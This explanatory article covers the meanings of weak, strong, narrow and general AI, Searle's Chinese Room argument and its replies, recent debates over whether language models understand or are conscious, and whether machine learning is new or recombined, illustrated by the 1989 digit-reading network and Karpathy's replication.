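# Weak and strong AI, and whether recent machine learning is new or recombined

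## What weak, strong, narrow and general AI mean, and what would count as new

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, recognising a face or proving a theorem. Writers often divide it into "weak" and "strong" AI, but they use these words for two different distinctions. One is about whether a computer program could literally understand anything, and the other is about whether a system does one kind of task or many. The sentence "all existing AI is weak" could therefore mean either that no existing machine is conscious or that none is versatile.

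Since about 2012, AI systems have gone from labelling photographs to winning at Go, holding conversations and proving theorems that specialists had been unable to prove. Some observers attribute this progress to invention. Others hold that engineers mostly combined methods from the 1980s and earlier and ran them on far more data and far larger computers. "New", too, has more than one meaning, and much of this disagreement depends on which one is used.

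### Whether a program could have a mind

The terms weak AI and strong AI come from the American philosopher John Searle's paper *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle defined weak AI as the view that the computer's main value in the study of the mind is as a powerful tool that lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", meaning that it literally understands things and has other cognitive states. Strong AI, as he defined it, also claims that such a program explains human thinking and does not merely help psychologists test their explanations. In that article, Searle did not object to weak AI and aimed his Chinese Room argument only at strong AI.

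Weak AI and strong AI, in Searle's sense, are therefore claims about computers, not types of machine. A spam filter is not an example of weak AI, since nobody uses it to study the mind. A brilliant robot would not be an example of strong AI either, though it might lead people to argue about whether strong AI is true.

Neither the weak nor the strong AI thesis is about how many things a program can do. Searle's own example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man gets a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a human reader answers no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI claimed that the program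 literally understood the stories, even though it could do very few things.

### How many tasks a system can do

A narrow AI system performs one task or a small family of tasks. A general one, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can handle or learn a wide range of tasks, and is typically measured against humans. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform, and whether it must learn new tasks for itself. Researchers have also proposed formal measures of generality, including the ARC-AGI puzzles.

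*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) gives an early definition of artificial general intelligence. It covers systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. The systems do not have to resemble the brain or be "conscious". Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

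Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, each of which somebody has described or which already exists.

| | No mind | A mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A pocket calculator | Schank's restaurant program, as supporters of strong AI described it |
| **General** | A machine that replaces people throughout industry without being conscious, which Gubrud's definition allows | A human being, or a computer equivalent if strong AI is true |

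All four descriptions make sense, but some of the machines they describe may be impossible. One might argue that nothing could match people in every area without understanding what it was doing, in which case the lower left cell would stay empty. This theory about how ability is connected to mind would need evidence. Anyone who uses "strong" to mean both general ability and having a mind assumes the theory without stating it.

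### How the words moved

Researchers wanted to build general systems before any of these terms existed. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that they named the General Problem Solver. It used what Newell and Simon called heuristic search, which they thought was also how people solve unfamiliar problems. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes the solver as tentatively picking an action, anticipating and evaluating the outcome, and backing up to try something else if the outcome looks bad. The General Problem Solver guided this search by finding a difference between the current state and the goal, then looking for an operation that would reduce it.

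The program was general only after somebody had done a good deal of preparation. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what it required before it could start on a problem:

- a description of the solution, or a test for recognising it;
- a set of terms for describing the starting point, the goal and the states in between;
- the operations that change one state into another, with the conditions for using them;
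- the possible differences between states, with tests to detect them;
- a table linking each difference to the operations that might remove it.

Simon conceded that there was some merit in the complaint that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into giving it this kind of structure. People did this structuring for the General Problem Solver.

Newell used "weak" to describe general methods, whereas a modern writer who calls a system "weak AI" usually means that it is narrow. In a 1969 article, he discussed methods that need very little knowledge of the task, such as hill climbing, which repeatedly takes the step that most improves the current position. He called these methods weak because they apply almost anywhere but are often inefficient. Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, illustrate this trade-off between generality and power with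 a simple equation. To solve something like x + 3 = 7, a program could try whole numbers one after another and test each. Rearranging the equation first gives a procedure that produces 4 immediately, without testing. But the slow program can also solve a quite different equation if someone changes the test, while the fast one solves only one problem. Laird and Newell, in *A Universal Weak Method*, suggested that the weak methods may underlie all intelligent systems.

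By the 1970s AI research was favouring specialised programs over general ones. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that the first major programs had each taken on one difficult task, such as checkers or symbolic integration. From about 1965 to 1975 researchers turned to generality and common sense, which they studied through small artificial puzzles, such as how a monkey could reach some bananas. They then moved to expert systems, programs that held extensive knowledge of one field. The reason was practical, according to Sacerdoti's *Automatic Problem Solving*, because the weak methods could not cope with problems of any significant complexity. A well-known expert system, R1, worked out how to assemble computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by about 1984 it contained 3,300 rules and descriptions of more than 7,000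 components.

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, measured how much specialised knowledge helped when they rebuilt part of R1, an expert system for configuring computers, inside Soar, a problem solver they intended for the full range of tasks. Without advice about which steps to prefer in this job, Soar needed 1,731 decision cycles to finish one small configuration task. Adding two rules of advice reduced this to 243, and adding eight more reduced it to 150. The figures come from a single task, and they understate how much people had to supply, because Soar already had a description of the components and the permitted moves. They still show why a company with computers to ship would prefer an expert system to a general one.

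Newell and Simon pursued general ability using methods they called weak, but they also held a view close to Searle's strong AI. As Ohlsson explains, they thought that explaining a piece of human behaviour means specifying a program that reproduces it. This is very nearly the second of the two claims that Searle grouped under strong AI.

After 1980 people began using Searle's word "strong" differently. Tyler, in *Against Strong AI*, a short talk on the term, guesses that they overheard experts discussing "the strong AI hypothesis" and took "strong" to describe the power of the machines, when it described the boldness of the hypothesis. He offers no documents for this, but his explanation is plausible. Tyler's own summary also departs from Searle's meaning. It describes weak AI as the idea that machines merely act as though they think, a version that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard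 textbook made familiar, while Searle's definition was about computers as tools for studying the mind.

According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was by the early 2000s using "strong AI" for roughly human-level ability and opposing it to "narrow AI". Goertzel was then editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin, provisionally titled "Real AI", and around 2002 he asked friends for a less provocative title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel disliked Kurzweil's pairing because the natural opposite of "strong", "weak", seemed an insult to systems like Deep Blue, which played chess very well, and because "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. He describes that meaning as the hypothesis that we should credit a system with a mind if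 it behaves as if it had one, but Searle's definition concerned what the right program would be, not what an observer should infer from behaviour. Some years later, someone pointed out to Goertzel that Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper about arms races prepared for a nanotechnology conference.

Many writers treat the new term as another synonym for strong AI, so it has not fully separated the two questions. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, complains that people use these terms inaccurately and mix them up, then defines two types of AI. Domain-specific systems, "sometimes also called weak AI", work for one task area only. Universal systems, which he equates with AGI and with strong AI, could learn autonomously and think abstractly, and would have creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. He places all existing systems in the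 domain-specific group, including large language models and Go programs. Rehak gives separate reasons for doubting that language models are general, but his definition would exclude them anyway. It would also exclude a machine that could do every job in the economy but had no feelings.

### Breadth and level of performance

In September 2026, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quoted Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying that many people now use "AGI" to mean either superhuman intelligence or something like having a soul. But how well a system performs is separate from how many things it can do. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, yet it is about as narrow as a machine can be. Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything a user could put into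 words.

So a system can become more skilled without becoming more general, or the reverse. A chess engine that gains another few hundred rating points is no more general than before, and a household robot might do a hundred chores badly. Goertzel adds that generality itself comes in degrees, since every real system, people included, is better at some kinds of problem than at others. A yes-or-no answer to "Is it AGI?" therefore depends on where the speaker sets the thresholds for both skill and generality.

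### The recombination claim and its vocabulary

The dispute about novelty usually starts from the recombination claim, which holds that recent progress in AI comes mainly from combining older building blocks and supplying them with more data and computing power. Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, credited greater computing resources for the advances in games, vision and language, achieved "pretty much with the same methods used in the '80s". Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, reported a common remark that the successful systems applied much the same statistical techniques as before to the vastly larger stores of data that the internet had made available.

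A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good.

Gradient descent is the usual way to adjust them. One defines a measure of error, L, works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

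new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Fitting a straight line to a scatter of points works the same way with only two weights, and Hawley notes that many courses on neural networks start with it.

Backpropagation calculates how the error at a network's output changes with each weight. It works backwards from the output layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus, and obtains all the derivatives at once with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. A large network may have billions of weights, and testing the effect of each one separately would mean running the network billions of times for a single training step.

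All of this requires a measurable error to reduce. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. This suits games and other tasks where success becomes visible only at the end.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For standard language models, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then by six. A model with one billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

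The dates of the underlying ideas favour the recombination claim. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed gradient descent in 1847. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons in 1943. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, though others had worked out versions of it earlier.

### Four things that "new" can mean

A system may contain a new part, meaning a method that nobody had used before. Defenders of the recombination claim usually look for such a part and find none, but their result depends on how finely they divide a system into parts. Most histories of AI count backpropagation as a part, but it is the seventeenth-century chain rule applied to a layered network. If the division is fine enough, every program consists of additions and multiplications, and nothing since the first computers has been new. The claim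 has content only if its defenders say at what level the parts are supposed to be old.

A system may instead be a new combination of known methods. The combination has a better claim to count as an invention if the methods failed when engineers first put them together and someone had to discover how to make them work together. If each method did its usual job and the results added up, there was little to discover.

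New scale means the same design with more weights, data or training compute. It is the easiest kind of novelty to measure and the one people most readily dismiss. Whether they are right to dismiss it depends on whether anyone could have predicted what the larger system would do, and on how much engineering it took to run a computation of that size.

The last item on the list is new ability, which means that the system does something no earlier system could do. Researchers can establish this by testing the system, without looking inside it. A system may therefore gain a new ability without being new in any of the other ways listed, for instance through more compute alone. It may also contain an ingenious new part and gain no new ability from it.

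Taken strictly, the recombination claim is that recent machine learning has few new parts, though the combinations and the scale are new. It is not a claim about what the systems can do. Someone who says that the methods date from the 1980s and someone who says that machines can now do things they never could before may therefore both be correct, and a fair amount of the public argument about AI is between people who treat these two statements as contradictory. They disagree once the first person infers that the achievement is unoriginal because its parts are old.

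### Assembly and originality

Economists who study innovation have mostly rejected that inference, because they think innovation ordinarily consists of combining things that already exist. Joseph Schumpeter, in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), defined development as carrying out new combinations of materials and forces that are already available. But he did not count more of the same as development, and remarked that one could add mail coaches indefinitely and never get a railway. By that reasoning, scale alone would not count as innovation in AI. Enlarging a network is not quite like adding coaches, though, because the existing coaches go on doing what they did before, while the weights of a larger network take on different values and may compute something different.

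W. Brian Arthur extended the idea in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that every technology is a combination of components that are themselves technologies, and that each successful combination becomes a component for later ones. The jet engine, for example, combined compressors, combustion chambers and turbines, which all existed already. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak had earlier tried this in a computer simulation that combined logic circuits at random, starting from one elementary type, and kept those that met a need on a list. It eventually produced circuits that could add eight-bit numbers. When they removed the simpler needs from the list, the complex circuits failed to appear because the simulation had not kept the intermediate circuits needed to build them. Arthur also argued that technology grows by harnessing natural phenomena nobody had used before, and that fundamentally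 new parts come from this rather than from recombination alone.

There is also statistical evidence from science. Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee, Michael Stringer and Ben Jones examined 17.9 million research papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often that pair appeared across the literature with how often it would appear by chance. They used this to score how conventional the paper's typical pairing was and how unusual its most unusual pairings were. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 percent with the most citations. Papers with mostly highly conventional pairings and a few unusual ones became hits about 9 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for papers with neither feature. Papers with only one of the two were near the 5 percent average.

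These figures are limited evidence, because citations measure attention rather than originality and pairs of journals only roughly represent pairs of ideas. The study also examined papers rather than working machines such as AI systems. Still, the pattern weakens the argument that familiar parts show an AI system isn't new. If influential work is mostly conventional with a little that is unusual, one would expect an AI system to have many familiar parts whether or not it was a breakthrough.

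## Searle's Chinese Room argument

Searle tested strong AI by imagining that he was the computer. He reasoned that we can test a theory of how all minds work by asking what it would be like if our own minds worked that way. His example was Schank's restaurant program, but he meant the argument to cover every computer program, however capable.

### The thought experiment

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room while people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which to him are meaningless squiggles. He also receives rules in English, which he understands. Using these rules, he matches symbols in one batch with symbols in another and chooses which symbols to pass back out. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone, which is all he means by calling the symbols "formal".

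The man in the room doesn't know what any of the Chinese writing is for. One batch is the program's stored knowledge of restaurants, which Schank's group called a script. Another is a story, and the last is a set of questions about it. The people outside call the symbols he passes back "answers" and the English rules he follows "the program". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and they get so good at writing them, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To someone outside, his Chinese and English answers are equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

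When Searle handles the Chinese symbols, he does what a computer does when it runs the program. The computer has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either. Some critics object that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agrees, and says that he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he understands no Chinese at all, and his argument needs only a clear case like this one.

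Searle made a more limited objection to strong AI's other claim, that the program explains human understanding. He argued that the program cannot be the whole explanation, because the man runs it without understanding Chinese. He admitted that he had not proved that programs play no part in how people understand English, but said that nobody had given a reason to think they do.

### The outline of the argument and its limits

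In 1984 Searle restated the argument in a more formal way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out like this:

- Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
- Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
- Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

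Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A belief about hamburgers has intentionality even if the believer doesn't intend to do anything.

Searle later added the premise that brains cause minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he concluded from this that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. A machine would need to match the brain's power to produce a mind, but not necessarily work the same way, just as an electric motor can match a petrol engine's power to move a car without burning anything. Searle did not claim to know which features of the brain supply that power.

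Searle accepted weak AI and also conceded that machines can obviously think, because people are machines of a kind. He wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and perhaps so could something with a quite different chemistry. He considered that last possibility a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He denied only that anything could understand solely because it ran the right program. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to think that a simulation of understanding would actually understand anything.

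### Four replies

Searle had already presented the argument at several universities, and his paper answers the objections he met there. People at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered this "systems reply" by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The system is then entirely inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle added that the same reasoning would credit his stomach with understanding, since it also takes things in, processes them and produces an output.

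His answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Jack Copeland's counterexample that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although we could not solve them ourselves. Another philosopher, David Cole, imagined asking the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle, and would seem to come from somebody with different memories and opinions. So if running the program did create a mind, it would be a different mind from the man's, and his ignorance of Chinese would be no evidence against it. The memorising story therefore leaves a gap in Searle's proof, but the gap doesn't show that there is a Chinese speaker in the room. To believe that, one needs an independent reason to think that running a program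 can create a mind, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The "robot reply", from Yale, is that words get their meaning from contact with the world, so a computer in a robot with a camera and arms could learn what a hamburger is by handling one. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He also pointed out that anyone who gives this reply admits that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

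That last point is right, so the robot reply abandons strong AI as Searle defined it. But a computer with the right connections to the world may still understand. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and things, which doesn't rule out other links. Many philosophers think causal links to the world help fix what words mean, whereas Searle thought of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness. Neither side can win this argument without first establishing what meaning is.

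Researchers at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They argued that if the speaker understands Chinese, the program must too. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

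The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle was relying on weaker evidence here than before. He could report from his own experience that he understood no Chinese, but nobody can report from experience whether the pipes do. In a thought experiment that challenges Searle's view, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to inputs just as the neurons did. The person would go on talking normally. Pylyshyn wrote that if Searle was right, the person would at some point stop meaning anything by the words, though no listener could tell when.

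David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, has proposed that a simulation is the real thing when, and only when, the property in question depends solely on how a system is organised. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness requires water, but a game of chess on a computer is a real game of chess. The question in the brain-simulator exchange is therefore whether understanding is more like wetness or more like chess, which the water-pipe example doesn't settle.

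The "other-minds reply", also from Yale, holds that we judge from people's behaviour that they understand, so we should judge a computer that behaves as they do in the same way. Searle answered that his question was what we attribute to others when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He argued that it can't be computation and its output alone, since those can occur without understanding. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with a mind, until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

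The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Searle's answer may be too short. If understanding makes no difference to behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured creatures that understand over creatures that merely compute. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because understanding might be how animals made of cells came to produce such behaviour, even if other machinery could produce it too. A harder problem is that Searle's answer assumes the Chinese Room has already shown computation without understanding, so someone who doubts the example will not accept the answer either.

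### The premise that carries the weight

All four exchanges depend on the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Few people deny that minds have contents, but some critics deny that a running program is purely syntactic, because it is a physical process in which one state causes the next. Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax doesn't suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The parody shows that the argument treats a running program as if it were only the program's text. But recipes call for flour, whereas the same program can run on silicon, pipes or a person with a pencil, and Searle's complaint was precisely that the material is treated as irrelevant. This leaves open whether the right organisation, in any material, can give symbols a meaning.

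Searle supports his conclusion with a thought experiment that relies on the reader's sense that nothing in the room knows Chinese. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls this reliance the argument's crucial weakness. People picture a man leafing through a thick book. But a large language model performs hundreds of trillions of operations to handle a complex request, and the man would need tens of thousands of lifetimes of error-free work to match that. A book that listed a reply to every possible five-minute Chinese message would need more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. We have no experience of anything like this, so our intuitions about it are weak evidence.

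Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in 1990. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, and might wrongly conclude that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Visible light needs oscillations far faster than any arm can produce. Searle therefore stated the premise with more confidence than his example can support, though these arguments do not show that the Chinese Room understands.

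### Large language models

Schank's group wrote their program's restaurant knowledge by hand, whereas the rules a large language model follows come from training, which sets the model's weights using vast amounts of text. Many current models also accept images and can operate other software, such as a calculator.

According to Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the way language models work refutes Searle's argument. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, or a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The article illustrates this with a chart of animals that has deadliness on one axis and speed on the other, where a rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). In a trained model, "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree". The article concludes that the model has a semantics, because the positions reflect what words mean. It also argues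 that a model that handles images can connect words to things. If someone points a phone camera at an apple, the model can name it and suggest a dessert.

Searle died in 2025, but his 1980 paper contains his likely answer. Running a trained model is arithmetic. A man with a list of the weights and unlimited time could do it all by hand, producing answers in Chinese without learning any Chinese. Searle said that his argument held for whatever formal principles one put into the computer, so it makes no difference that training produced the weights. A word's position in the model's vector space relates it only to other words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this kind of situation to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Pictures and the results from a calculator also reach the model as numbers, just as pictures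 reached the man in the robot.

I think Searle's position holds up against the new technology about as well as it did against the old objections. Someone who accepts his premise has no reason to abandon it because of word positions or cameras. But for someone who thinks symbols get their meaning from their relations to each other or to the world, the case that language models understand is correspondingly better, because they have far more of both kinds of relation than Schank's program had.

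Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test (2020) resembles the Chinese Room but makes a testable prediction. An octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the line and impersonates one of them. Because the octopus has never seen an island or a coconut, Bender and Koller expected it to fail when the other person asked for help with something new, such as building a coconut catapult. Schwitzgebel observes that later models have done surprisingly well at tasks that seemed to demand this kind of understanding. Their success is evidence against the prediction about what a system trained on text could do, but not against Searle's argument, which assumed perfect answers from the start.

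### Recent arguments about understanding and consciousness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a conclusion close to Searle's by a different argument. They argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, and that it cannot plausibly have them. They reject the suggestions that a model can borrow meanings by deferring to human speakers and that meaning consists purely of relations among concepts. They accept that people can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs.

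Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view, that systems like ChatGPT understand, believe and intend. They start from what the systems do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from descriptions like "it only predicts the next word". Answering a question takes knowledge, they argue, and knowledge takes belief. They leave consciousness out of the argument. The two pairs of philosophers disagree from the first step, over whether ChatGPT answers questions at all, because a string of meaningless symbols is not an answer. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a reason to count the output as answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's denial that the model has intentions also needs a reason, one that doesn't assume it has no mind.

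Schwitzgebel argues that fluent talk is poor evidence that language models are conscious, though he does not conclude that they lack consciousness. He compares them to the viceroy butterfly, which has evolved to look like the poisonous monarch. The viceroy may be poisonous, but its wings are no evidence of this, so one would have to find out in some other way. Similarly, developers train language models to produce text that resembles human text, and this training already explains why the models sound as if they understood. Schwitzgebel grants that his argument would be weaker for systems whose training rewarded success in the world more than resemblance to people.

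Models' statements about themselves are no better as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether it understood English words. Under further questioning, it replied that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning.

Understanding and consciousness may also be separable. A dog presumably has experiences without understanding English, and some philosophers think that a program could understand English without experiencing anything. The 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, but Searle later described the Chinese Room as showing that a program isn't enough for consciousness either. Experts disagree on this. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2025 interview that AI systems were already conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026)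 that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, a view similar to Searle's. Elamrani's *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) judges that current systems are most likely not conscious in the human sense, though some theories allow for the possibility. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers that Schwitzgebel cites, 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100. Schwitzgebel himself thinks nobody knows, and few of the researchers surveyed study consciousness.

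### Test scores and new methods

No model's test score can settle whether Searle was right, because he assumed from the outset that the room would answer perfectly. Scores could still be evidence for someone who rejects his argument, but one has to decide what behaviour is evidence of before using them to draw conclusions about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if thought is more than computation, a computer might have whatever else thought requires, so its apparent thinking would not necessarily be fake.

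Searle's argument also does not depend on whether a program's methods are old or new. It applies to a language model just as it applied to Schank's scripts, and it would apply to any future program. Some of Searle's critics think the type of program matters. The Churchlands agreed with him that a system like the one in the room understands nothing, but thought that a brain-like network might. Their distinction was based on how a system works, so a network designed in the 1950s would have met their description as well as one from 2026. Whether recent machine learning is new or recombined therefore makes no difference to strong AI.

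Russell and Norvig write in their textbook that most AI researchers take it for granted that machines can act intelligently and, as long as a program works, don't care whether people call the result real intelligence or a simulation. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the program to work, since Searle's argument sets no limit on what a program can do. The question is harder to ignore when deciding how to treat the machines. *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismissed the possibility of conscious chatbots, while Anthropic, which makes a chatbot, was introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models.

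## Image recognition from the 1989 digit reader to AlexNet

Image recognition is a good test of the claim that recent machine learning recombines older ideas. AlexNet, which made neural networks the standard method for recognizing photographs after 2012, has the same basic design as a program that read handwritten digits in 1989. Researchers have since rebuilt both, and newer systems overtook them long ago.

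### How a convolutional network works

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. In the simplest kind of neural network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network instead uses filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath it and adds up the results.

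Here is a filter that responds where a dark area on the left meets a bright area on the right (0 is black and 1 is white):

```
Image          Filter        Result
0 0 1 1        -1  1         0 2 0
0 0 1 1        -1  1         0 2 0
0 0 1 1                      0 1 0
0 0 0 0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers four black pixels, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, it covers a black and a white pixel in each of two rows:

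(−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2

After another step, the filter covers four white pixels, and the sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The grid of results, or feature map, has its highest numbers along the edge. At the bottom, only half of the filter lies on the edge, so the sum is 1.

This filter has four weights however large the image is, whereas connecting all 16 pixels to all nine results would take 144. It also detects the same edge anywhere in the picture. The network applies a fixed function to each sum, and the next layer slides its own filters over the feature maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Many networks also have pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by replacing each small block with its average or largest value. Backpropagation and gradient descent can set the filters' weights, so nobody has to write them by hand.

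### The 1989 digit reader

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a network of this kind at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The digits came from zip codes on mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. They used 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing, each 16 by 16 pixels.

The network had 9,760 adjustable numbers, which *LeCun 1989 CNN*, a modern re-implementation, lists layer by layer. The first layer had 12 feature maps of 8 × 8 units, and each unit took input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. With separate weights for each unit, this layer would have needed 768 × 25 = 19,200 weights. Because all the units in a map shared one set, it needed only 12 × 25 = 300, plus one adjustable constant for each of the 768 units. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0 percent of the test digits, compared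 with an average of 2.5 percent for two people who tried the same test.

Even this network was largely a combination of existing ideas. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a companion paper about a smaller version, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) traced weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams and noted that their layers resembled those of the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima had developed around 1980. The Neocognitron learned without labelled answers, whereas the Bell Labs group trained their network with backpropagation. A year earlier, the system described in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) had still relied on hand-designed filters.

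The network only identified single digits, after Postal Service contractors had located each zip code and separated its digits. Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged that some of these earlier steps were very hard. About half of the smaller network's misreadings came from badly separated digits. The approach was still useful, and by 2001 a larger descendant was reading an estimated 20 million cheques a day, about a tenth of the US total.

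### Karpathy's replication

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network for *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). The original images seemed to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection, and used the same numbers of training and test images as the 1989 paper. He had to guess some details that the paper left out. His version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.09 percent of the test digits.

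Karpathy then added modern techniques one at a time, keeping each one as he went. The 1989 network had been trained to output +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the others. He made it output ten probabilities and set the training error to −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct digit. After this change it made no mistakes on the training images but still misread 4.38 percent of the test images. This is overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

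Next he switched to AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. To reduce overfitting, he varied the training images by shifting them at random by up to one pixel. He also added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. At the same time he adopted rectified units, which turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

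| Version of the network | Training images | Test error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rebuild | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With probabilities as outputs | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| With AdamW as well | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| With shifted images as well | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| With dropout and rectified units as well | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Rebuild without the modern techniques | 50,000 | 2.74% |
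| Rebuild with all of them | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Karpathy kept the network's size and the computation it needed to read a digit essentially the same throughout, so the experiment separates the effect of better training from that of a bigger network. Better techniques alone removed about 60 percent of the errors, and seven times as much data alone removed about a third. The techniques needed nearly four times as much training, but he checked that extra training did not help the original version much.

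The table is less reliable as a ranking of the techniques. Karpathy tested each one only on top of those before it, and another order might have given different gains. The rise from 4.09 to 4.38 percent is about six digits and could be chance. He also judged every change on the same 2,007 images, so his choices may suit those images slightly better than new ones.

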